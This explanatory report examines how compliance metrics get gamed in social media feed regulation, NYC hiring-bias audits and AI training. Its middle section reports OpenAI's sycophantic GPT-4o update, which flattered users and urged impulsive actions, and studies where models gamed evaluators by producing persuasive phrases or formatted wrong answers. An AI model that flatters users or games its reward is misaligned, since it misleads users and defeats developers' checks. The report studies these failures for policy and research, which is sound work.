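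None of these studies measured sleep, self-harm or depression in teenagers, which are the main concerns of the new laws. There is less research on minors. Moehring and colleagues describe good evidence that long hours on social media take time from sleep. They also describe several experiments in which researchers posed as minors, engaged with harmful material and were then shown much more of it. However, they say that too little research separates the effects of ranking from the effects of other parts of a platform.

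### Europe: a duty to assess and reduce risk

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including how their recommender systems contribute to those risks, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures in response. These platforms must also disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and undergo yearly independent audits. The Act does not tell them what to optimise. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

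TikTok is the main test of these duties. According to Moehring and colleagues, the two key metrics for its recommender system are how many users it keeps and how much time they spend on the app. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026.

The first, on 6 February, dealt with addictive design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding, in its risk assessment, signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also describes TikTok's screen-time tools as easy to dismiss. It wants the company to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks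 and adapt its recommender system.

Findings on minors' accounts followed in July. On 6 November the Commission turned to "rabbit holes", where watching one video about sadness or body image leads to a long series of similar ones. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* treats the repetition as a possible source of harm, even if each video is acceptable on its own.

As of mid-November 2026, these findings were still preliminary. TikTok can examine the file and reply before the Commission decides, and the case could also end in a settlement. Another part of the investigation, on advertising transparency, closed in December 2025 when TikTok accepted binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*.

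The Commission can see far more than the public can, and it examined TikTok's internal data and documents as well as its published risk assessments. The published assessments show how a company can fulfil a reporting duty without measuring what matters. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, analyses TikTok's 2025 report, in which the company groups extended use, repetitive content, dangerous challenges and other problems into one category with a single set of ratings. TikTok rates the risk "Medium-High" before its countermeasures and "Medium" after.

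TikTok's main measure against rabbit holes is software that spaces out similar videos, but the report does not say how much repetition it allows. To support the lower rating, the company cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that the software handles videos that do not break the rules, so the number of removals cannot be used to judge whether it works. ECNL (2026) also found that readers could not verify another "Medium" rating in the report, for risks to fundamental rights.

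Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* compares the risk reports with documents from US lawsuits, which fill in some of what the reports leave out. Between January 2024 and January 2025, only 1.5 per cent of TikTok users turned on screen-time breaks. The documents also indicate that TikTok's leadership at first required new screen-time tools to reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent. Under that limit, the heaviest teenage users would still have spent nearly six hours a day on the app. If this account is right, TikTok offered regulators a safety measure while a second, internal metric limited how well it could work.

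TikTok calls the February findings "categorically false". Its more substantial objection, RTÉ reports, is that scientists do not agree on the effects of screen time. The company quoted a 2025 UNICEF study that found no clear evidence that screen time directly harms children's mental health. This is a fair objection to any rule that treats time spent as a harm in itself. It is a weaker defence against the charge that TikTok left out of its assessment data it had on night-time use, because uncertainty about a risk is a reason to examine the data. The same UNICEF passage suggests that time spent is not the main influence on whether children encounter harm, but this does little to answer the November findings about what the feed shows them.

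The remedies could still fail, because a regulator can easily check whether TikTok has removed infinite scroll but has no obvious way to test whether it has "adapted" its recommender system. TikTok could change the system's weights slightly and satisfy the wording. Isola argues that the test should be the outcome, meaning how often and for how long users receive harmful sequences of videos. That would be a better compliance metric, but someone would have to define a harmful sequence, and TikTok could then learn to recommend sequences that fall just outside the definition.

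The EU is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which may require companies to give people effective controls for switching off autoplay and infinite scroll. TikTok's figures show that few people use such controls when they are off by default, so the default will probably matter more than whether a switch exists. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues for binding design rules instead of further small adjustments.

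### New York and California: no personalised feed by default

Two US states have chosen a simpler approach for minors. Instead of asking companies to assess their feeds, they restrict personalised ones.

New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, which the governor signed in June 2024, bars large platforms from showing anyone under 18 an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. It also bans notifications about such feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees. An addictive feed is one that selects posts using information about the user or the device, including past behaviour. Posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow do not count, nor do search results or private messages. If a parent refuses consent, the platform must still give the minor access to a version without the personalised feed.

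The state attorney general published the final rules on 28 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 25 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes Rules For The SAFE For Kids Act*, the attorney general can bring cases only after 24 July 2027. Penalties can reach $5,000 per violation.

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, or SB 976, works in much the same way. In late 2024 a federal district court let the law's limits on feeds take effect while blocking other parts. The Ninth Circuit appeals court largely upheld the law in September 2025. Google, Meta and TikTok then asked a judge to block it, and the judge refused in August 2026. The law gives California's attorney general until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules on checking users' ages. Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom has signed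 another law that goes further, barring companies from offering teenagers personalised accounts with addictive features.

The main objection is free speech. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has argued in court that SB 976 violates teenagers' own rights. Its case, set out in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026), is that the state is keeping young people from receiving other users' speech. The 2024 decision partly answered this objection by separating the parts of an algorithm that express a point of view, such as deciding what to remove, from functional parts, such as optimising for time spent.

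The August 2026 ruling went in a similar direction. The judge described a personalised feed as a "mirror" of the user's own interests, not as the company's speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). This helps the state's case but fits poorly with the research. If Milli and colleagues are right, an engagement-ranked feed reflects what people react to, which in politics often differs from what they want to see.

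These laws have an advantage over the DSA, because a regulator does not need to judge whether a company's weights are good for anyone. It only has to check what information the feed uses and whether the company verified ages and obtained consent. New York will require companies to test their age checks every year and keep the results for at least ten years. But a regulator enforcing these laws learns almost nothing about what the feed optimises, for minors or adults.

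Companies would still have several ways to raise engagement. Since posts from followed accounts are exempt in New York, a platform could press teenagers to follow hundreds of accounts on the day they join. It could repeatedly prompt them to ask a parent for consent. It could also choose an age check that mistakes many 16-year-olds for adults, although the accuracy requirements are meant to prevent this. The New York law does not cover infinite scroll or autoplay, so a chronological feed could still use both.

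New York also uses a metric to decide which platforms its law covers. According to Hunton's *New York Attorney General Releases Final Rules for SAFE for Kids Act*, the law applies if monthly users spend at least 20 per cent of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. Suppose the average user spends ten hours a month on a platform, 2.1 of them (21 per cent) on such feeds. If the company adds a game that takes up another 36 minutes a month, the share falls to 19.8 per cent and the law no longer applies, although nobody spends less time on the feed. This would not help TikTok, where the feed is most of the product, but it could help messaging or gaming apps near the threshold.

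The evidence for the remedy is also weak. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James and Governor Hochul Release Final SAFE for Kids Act* links algorithmic feeds to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders, but such links could arise partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. Moehring and colleagues cite studies in which chronological feeds, the usual replacement, reduced engagement but exposed users to more abuse and more untrustworthy content. Chronological order also rewards whoever posts most often, so the obvious way to game it is to post spam.

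Supporters can reply that parents can consent to the personalised feed and teenagers can still search for whatever they like. The ban on night notifications is also better supported than the rest, because there is better evidence on lost sleep than on ranking.

### "Better Feeds": disclose the metrics and measure the long run

Moehring and colleagues think there are alternatives to ranking feeds by engagement or in chronological order. They would let companies personalise feeds and even use some engagement data, but require them to disclose what they optimise and to test whether users benefit. Their proposals are guidance for lawmakers, so there is no enforcement record by which to judge them.

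The first group of proposals would have platforms disclose the data and weights in their recommender systems, the metrics they use for long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that build their feeds. The team metrics are probably the most useful to disclose, because staff whose bonuses depend on time spent will find ways to raise it, whatever the company says publicly. Moehring and colleagues found that in existing EU disclosures, platforms list the signals they use, but only TikTok and Snap reveal anything about how much weight signals carry, and no platform discloses the metrics it uses to evaluate systems or teams.

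Companies can object that their weights are trade secrets. To address this, the report proposes publishing only which quarter of the ranking each weight falls into. That protects the exact numbers but hides how far apart they are. If a system has 20 weights, the disclosure would look the same whether the top five were 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 or 10, 11, 12, 13 and 300. Facebook's 30 points for a comment might have appeared only as "top quarter". Publishing weights also tells creators what to aim at, though the Polish party worked that out without seeing the weights.

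The second proposal is a long-term holdout experiment. A platform would exempt a randomly chosen group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, compare them with everyone else, and publish the combined results after an independent audit. Companies already test most changes, but often briefly and against short-term metrics. Suppose a company makes 40 changes in a year and each raises time spent by 0.5 per cent in a two-week test. Together they raise it by about 22 per cent. Comparison with users who kept the old design would show whether the extra time came with more satisfaction or with more regret and less sleep.

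This would produce causal evidence from a real platform, which neither the DSA's risk reports nor the state laws require. It still has gaps that a company could exploit. The comparison covers only changes made after the experiment starts, so it misses any harmful design that both groups already have. Held-out users also see posts from creators who have adapted to the new ranking, which makes the two groups more alike than users of two separate platforms would be. The company also chooses which outcomes to measure.

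That choice is the weakest point in the proposals for US law. Moehring and colleagues would not require any specific measure of long-term value, and they include daily use over time among the measures a platform might track. A company could therefore report that people open the app every day and call this value. As a safeguard, they propose that public authorities run their own surveys across platforms, which need no company data. Regulators in the UK and Australia already do this. The report mentions a 2024 Harris poll in which almost half of Generation Z users reportedly regretted the invention of TikTok, X and Snapchat, while far fewer regretted YouTube or Netflix. A company would find such surveys harder to manipulate than its own dashboard, but they need careful questions, because regretting that a product exists differs from regretting one's own use of it.

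The report also proposes that feeds for minors serve long-term value by default. This may be hard to defend in a US court. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, describes a March 2026 ruling on another California law, the Age-Appropriate Design Code. The judges let much of that law stand for now, but found its rules on children's "best interests" and "material detriment" too vague for businesses to follow. "Long-term value" seems vague in the same way. When a company knows too little about what benefits minors, the report's fallback is a non-personalised feed. That rule is much clearer, but it brings back the chronological feed and its spam.

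## Adding a second reward signal: ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Part of the update was a new reward signal, a score that developers use in training to make a model produce higher-scoring answers more often. OpenAI based this signal on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Like clicks on a social media feed, these ratings record a quick reaction, and people may react well to an answer that does them no good.

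OpenAI already scored answers for things such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Users' ratings could catch mistakes that those scores missed, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Adding the ratings was a reasonable attempt to diversify the reward signals, but the resulting model was worse.

### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company published a more detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025.

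GPT-4o was the language model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. To update such a model, OpenAI first trains it on example answers written by people or by existing models. It then has the model answer many prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and trains the model on those scores. The resulting model depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

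The April update changed how OpenAI used ratings, users' stored memories and newer data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to the quirks of the people who judge them instead of improving the answers. Besides praising users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

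The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible but hard to check. The company called it an early assessment and said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It did not publish the weights or a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal.

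### How a small weight can change the winner

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal but 0.4 on thumbs-up, because some users dislike criticism. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs-up. These scores and the weights in the table are invented.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs-up | Total, thumbs-up weight 0.20 | Total, weight 0.25 | Total, weight 0.30 |
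|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.675 | 0.69 |

The candid answer scores higher on the main signal alone. With weights of 0.7 for the main signal and 0.3 for thumbs-up ratings, the candid answer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68, and the flattering one gets 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. Training now favours flattery, even though the main signal has more than twice the weight.

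The table also shows how changes that look harmless separately can do damage together. The flattering answer overtakes the candid one at a thumbs-up weight of about 0.29. If the weight starts at 0.20 and two changes each add 0.05, either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but both together raise the weight to 0.30 and put the flattering answer ahead.

One remedy is for OpenAI to set a floor, rejecting any answer that scores below 0.7 on the main signal. The flattering answer would then fail and the candid one would win. However, a slightly better flattering answer that scored 0.7 on the main signal and 0.9 on thumbs-up ratings would pass the floor and again beat the candid answer, with a total of 0.76. Training tends to produce such answers, so a floor works only to the extent that the main signal penalises flattery.

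More ratings would not have solved the problem either, because a liking for agreement pushes many users' ratings in the same direction.

Myra Cheng and colleagues studied people's liking for sycophantic answers in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, talking to a sycophantic model made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated the sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use that model again. The models date from 2025, so the 50 per cent figure may not hold for current ones, but the finding about ratings applies to any developer that trains models on user ratings.

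### Why the update passed its tests

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The results of both generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and was researching emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured either.

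The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the metrics it uses in such tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Training had rewarded the model for better ratings, so good ratings in the test showed that the training had worked as designed. To find out whether the training had also made the model sycophantic, OpenAI needed a measure that the training had not rewarded.

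Expert testers spend time talking to each new OpenAI model before launch, and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They had not been explicitly told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, goes further, saying the testers had been told to focus on tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between acting on the testers' unease, which nobody could quantify, and relying on the positive metrics. It launched the model and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

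OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with deception, hallucination, personality or other behaviour can now block a release. It committed to acting on qualitative warnings even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process, consider an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

These rules address OpenAI's mistake at launch by letting a tester's judgement overrule a metric. But OpenAI wrote them for itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its managers follow them. A sycophancy test can also become a target, and developers may then produce a model that avoids the flattery in the test but still flatters in other ways.

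The launch rules also do not change the reward signal. For that, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a rating given seconds after an answer, but it could still reward dependence, because someone who relies on a chatbot for approval may be satisfied with it for months.

### The economics of partly measured work

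In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a general model of this problem. In their model, workers have several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure well. If the employer pays for measured results, workers move effort from the other tasks to the measured ones. A stronger incentive can therefore leave the employer worse off, even when every measurement is accurate.

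Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI training. The developer takes the employer's place and the AI model the worker's, with limited computation as its effort. Quality has many dimensions, and the developer's evaluation covers only some of them. Each dimension *i* matters to the developer with weight *w*, and the evaluation rewards it with weight *r*. The AI model then behaves as if the dimension had this weight:

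- λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it
- (1 − λ)*w* if it does not

Here λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much the evaluation drives the AI model's behaviour, as opposed to goals the model absorbed from its developer. Unmeasured qualities lose some of their weight whenever λ is above zero.

Suppose the developer values pleasantness and candour equally (*w* = 1 for both), but the evaluation measures only pleasantness, with *r* = 1 and λ = 0.5. Pleasantness then has an effective weight of 1 and candour 0.5. If the quality achieved is the square root of the effort spent, an even split of effort is best. The AI model instead spends 80 per cent on pleasantness and 20 per cent on candour, even though the reward for pleasantness is not set too high.

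Wang and Huang use sycophancy as an example. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward will give satisfaction more weight than the developer would want. They propose that developers check for such problems before release by listing the qualities that matter, estimating how much each matters (its true weight), and calculating how strongly the reward model responds to it (its effective weight). The ratio of effective to true weight, which they call a distortion index, is meant to show which qualities the model will put too much or too little effort into.

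The index is useful for ranking risks, but its absolute level can mislead. The paper treats a measured quality with an index below 1 as getting too little effort. In the example above, lowering *r* for pleasantness to 0.8 reduces its index to 0.9, yet the AI model still spends about 76 per cent of its effort on pleasantness, well above the ideal half. Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities.

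The theory also predicts that gaming will get worse as AI models use more tools, because tools can interact. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so a developer whose testing budget grows in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of the possible interactions. One could object that a single evaluator could judge the whole result. Wang and Huang reply that a single score compresses every quality into one number and leaves most of them uncontrolled. This seems too strong, since a score that weighted every quality correctly would cause no distortion, but in practice nobody knows how to build one.

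The paper's main result rests on mostly mild assumptions: the evaluation misses something, resources are finite, and training affects behaviour. It also assumes that an AI model acts as if it were dividing a budget between separate qualities. When qualities go together, for example when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and clarity, effort on the measured one also helps the other, so the distortion shrinks. Wang and Huang have not yet tested their predictions experimentally. The larger obstacle for a regulator is access, because calculating the index requires either the reward model itself or many trials with it.

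### Do several reward models work better than one?

Developers can combine signals that measure different things, as in the thumbs-up case, or combine the scores of several reward models that measure the same thing. A reward model is a program trained on people's choices between answers to predict their choices between new ones. Each reward model has flaws that a language model can learn to exploit, but a combined group, called an ensemble, should be harder to exploit if its members have different flaws.

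Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* with groups of five reward models. The models in each group performed almost equally well on ordinary data but disagreed about the answers of a language model that had trained against one of them. Ensembles were better than single reward models at picking the best of many candidate summaries. With the largest reward models, a single model's picks beat the original system's summaries 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.3 per cent for an ensemble whose members differed only in their final training and 90 per cent for one whose members had separate initial training.

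The gaming did not stop, though. In one experiment, training for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list format to about half, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the researchers trained for summary quality, and lost numerical details when they trained for factual accuracy. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so combining the models could not correct the problem.

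Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how quickly shared errors limit the benefit. If *J* judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of their mean has a variance of

σ² × (1/*J* + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*).

With a correlation of 0.5, four judges reduce the variance to 62.5 per cent of a single judge's, and no number of judges can reduce it below 50 per cent. One of their panels of four real reward models gave the same benefit as about 1.5 independent judges.

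Agreement among judges also cannot show whether they share an error. If every judge scores a flattering answer 0.2 points too high, their scores look the same as if the answer were 0.2 points better. Detecting the error takes outside evidence of quality, such as an answer key. Afrin and Shihab did find that, in a test on school mathematics, an ensemble of five judges picked a correct answer about 3 percentage points more often than single judges did. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. The test used a weak model that solved only 3 per cent of the problems, so the size of the benefit may differ for stronger models.

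A model can still learn to game an ensemble if it is trained for long enough. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics without an answer key. They rewarded it when an evaluator, at first the same model, judged its answer correct. Accuracy rose from roughly 30 per cent to over 90, then collapsed as training continued, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse.

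Showing the evaluator some correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts did this for 1 per cent of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and at 10 per cent it stayed stable. This suggests that a developer with limited money should spend it on a few reliable checks before adding more judges. Reliable checks are harder to create for flattery, because advice about a marriage or a business has no answer key. Developers could still use cases where a user insists on a false claim, though a model might learn to correct such claims and still flatter people about their plans.

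Another option is to stop optimisation earlier. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that optimising a proxy harder eventually reduced the true reward in 19.3 per cent of experiments in small simulated environments. It also proposes a method for stopping before that point. Rentschler and Roberts note that early stopping avoids the collapse without fixing the evaluator's weakness. In their experiment, it also relied on measuring true accuracy.

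Even valid reward signals can encourage gaming when they are combined. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a model equally for correct mathematics, proper format and keeping to a length limit. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earned two of the three rewards. Its average accuracy on three sets of problems fell from 55.9 per cent before training to 37.5 per cent at the end.

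Doubling the weight of accuracy relative to each of the other rewards raised accuracy to only 45.9 per cent. Yuan and colleagues raised it to 60.7 per cent by adjusting the weights during training, giving more weight to any reward that lagged, fluctuated or stopped improving. The gain was small for general chat, where the rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together.

The method might not have helped OpenAI. It assumes that every reward signal is worth increasing, and Yuan and colleagues warn that it does not check the rewards themselves. If a candid model had lagged on thumbs-up ratings, the method could have given those ratings more weight and made the flattery worse.

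Ensembles also cost more, because a developer has to train and run every member. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes attempts to save money by giving several scoring parts a common base. This may have a drawback, since Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with the same initial training shared more errors.

### What public authorities have asked for

Public authorities have responded to flattering and companion-like chatbots, but the main responses of 2025 did not regulate the reward signal.

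In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, how their chatbots generate answers, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers. Honest answers could reveal what the companies reward in training. However, the FTC issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, which does not by itself oblige a company to change anything.

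Dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies in December 2025 about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, warnings to users and independent audits. These requests came closest to addressing the failure in the GPT-4o case, where OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. The letter itself has no legal force, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection law. A company could pass a test of outputs while training on the ratings that encourage flattery.

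California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is binding. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would also have restricted reward techniques that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. The reminder may interrupt a long conversation, but it does not change how the model was trained to respond.

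From July 2027, operators must also report how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number is hard to interpret as a compliance metric. A high count could mean that a chatbot attracts or harms distressed people, or that it is good at recognising them. An operator could also raise the count by showing the referral to almost everyone.

A law could require developers to disclose their reward signals and the weight given to each, as Moehring and colleagues propose for feeds. A regulator would then have known in April 2025 that OpenAI had started to reward thumbs-up ratings. The regulator would not have known that the combined changes made the model flatter users, because OpenAI itself learned that only after release. The disclosures would also go out of date quickly, since OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year.

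## A bias measure required by law: New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish figures on how their hiring software treats men, women and racial groups. The law sets no acceptable level for these figures, just as California sets none for its count of crisis referrals. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls Local Law 144 the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

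The goal is hiring without discrimination. The compliance metric is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups.

### What employers have to measure and publish

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank, classify or recommend job applicants and candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice.

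For each group, the auditor calculates a selection rate, the share of applicants who move forward. Then:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The auditor also calculates the ratio for each racial and ethnic group and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

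The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and wrote the rules for applying it. The department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of an employer that scores applicants for "culture fit". Asian women in the example have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the law would let the employer keep using the tool. The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

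In practice, employers still have a number to aim for. US regulators have long used the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but it requires auditors to calculate the same ratio, so a published 0.7 could help someone who wants to sue.

The metric also leaves out much of what people mean by fair hiring. It covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. In 2023, the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) reached its first settlement in a case of algorithmic hiring bias, over software that rejected older applicants. As with the hospital risk score, equal results between groups do not show that a tool finds the right people.

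### Employers decide whether the law applies

Employers can most easily avoid the audit by concluding that the law does not apply to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 51 per cent of the weight and a manager's rating the rest therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but weights the two equally does not. The law also does not cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people have not applied.

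Wright and colleagues tested how many employers' bias audits and notices a job applicant could find. In October and November 2023, 155 students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 253 did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such software, some may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition, and others may have sent notices by email. Researchers can count the employers that complied, but they cannot tell how many of the rest were required to. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

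The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the search was done within months of the law taking effect, so the exact rate may not hold for other employers or later years. Later counts were also low. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) cites a crowd-sourced tracker that listed 25 companies with published reports. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports covering 116 audits.

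Of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found in the audits employers published, only nine were below 0.8. Hiring software in New York may be mostly fair by this measure, but people in the audit industry interviewed for *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results.

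These recollections come from people who sell audits, but those people have seen the unpublished reports and researchers have not. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They cannot prove that employers publish selectively, and that employer may have stopped using the tool. Still, selective publication seems the most likely explanation for at least part of the pattern.

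An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason to keep it private. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the published audit would be evidence in it.

### Choosing the data

An employer that does publish an audit can still influence the result through the data. The table shows an invented employer that uses one tool to fill two kinds of job.

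| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.50, for women |
| Job 2 | 20 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.67, for men |
| Both jobs pooled | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job has a gap large enough to draw scrutiny under the four-fifths rule, but the gaps run in opposite directions and cancel out when the auditor pools the data. A woman applying for the first job is half as likely as a man to move forward, yet the published figure suggests perfect equality.

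The rules allow this, and even let several employers combine their data in one audit. The department's guidance does not require those employers to have used the tool for the same type of position. An employer can rely on such an audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool.

Pooling data across employers can almost completely hide one employer's bad result. Suppose a vendor's other clients have used a tool on 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and it selected 30 per cent of each. A new employer adds data on 100 men and 100 women, from whom the tool selected 30 men and 10 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.33 for that employer but 0.99 for the pool.

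Pooling can also make an honest employer's tool look biased. Suppose a tool selects half of all applicants for one job and a tenth for another, with the same rates for men and women. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the pooled selection rates are 42 per cent for men and 18 per cent for women. The ratio is 0.43, although neither job has a gap. Reporting each job separately would fix both errors, but the smaller samples would be noisier.

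It makes sense to permit pooling because a small firm may hire too few people to produce meaningful figures of its own, and a new user has no figures at all. The rules also permit an audit on test data, meaning any data that did not come from real use of the tool, when there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit. But the department has not defined statistical significance or set any requirements for test data. The report only has to include the source of the data and the auditor's reason for using it.

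An employer that never asks applicants for their race or sex can end up in this category. The auditor may not estimate race from names and addresses, a method the hospital playbook suggests, and can use only other employers' data or test data. An employer that does not want to know its own ratio therefore has a reason not to collect this information.

Employers can also limit the data to a particular region or period if the report explains why. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses Local Law 144 to illustrate how much the rules leave to auditors, including how they access the algorithm and interpret the evidence. The employer or vendor usually hires and pays the auditor, so the auditor has little reason to object to a convenient choice.

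Another rule lets auditors skip the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. This was meant to avoid misleading figures from tiny samples, but a percentage is a poor way to do that. An auditor could leave out a group of 1,900 people among 100,000 applicants, even though its ratio would be quite reliable. In the city's own "culture fit" example, the auditor would have to include groups of only four people, because each is 2.4 per cent of the total of 168.

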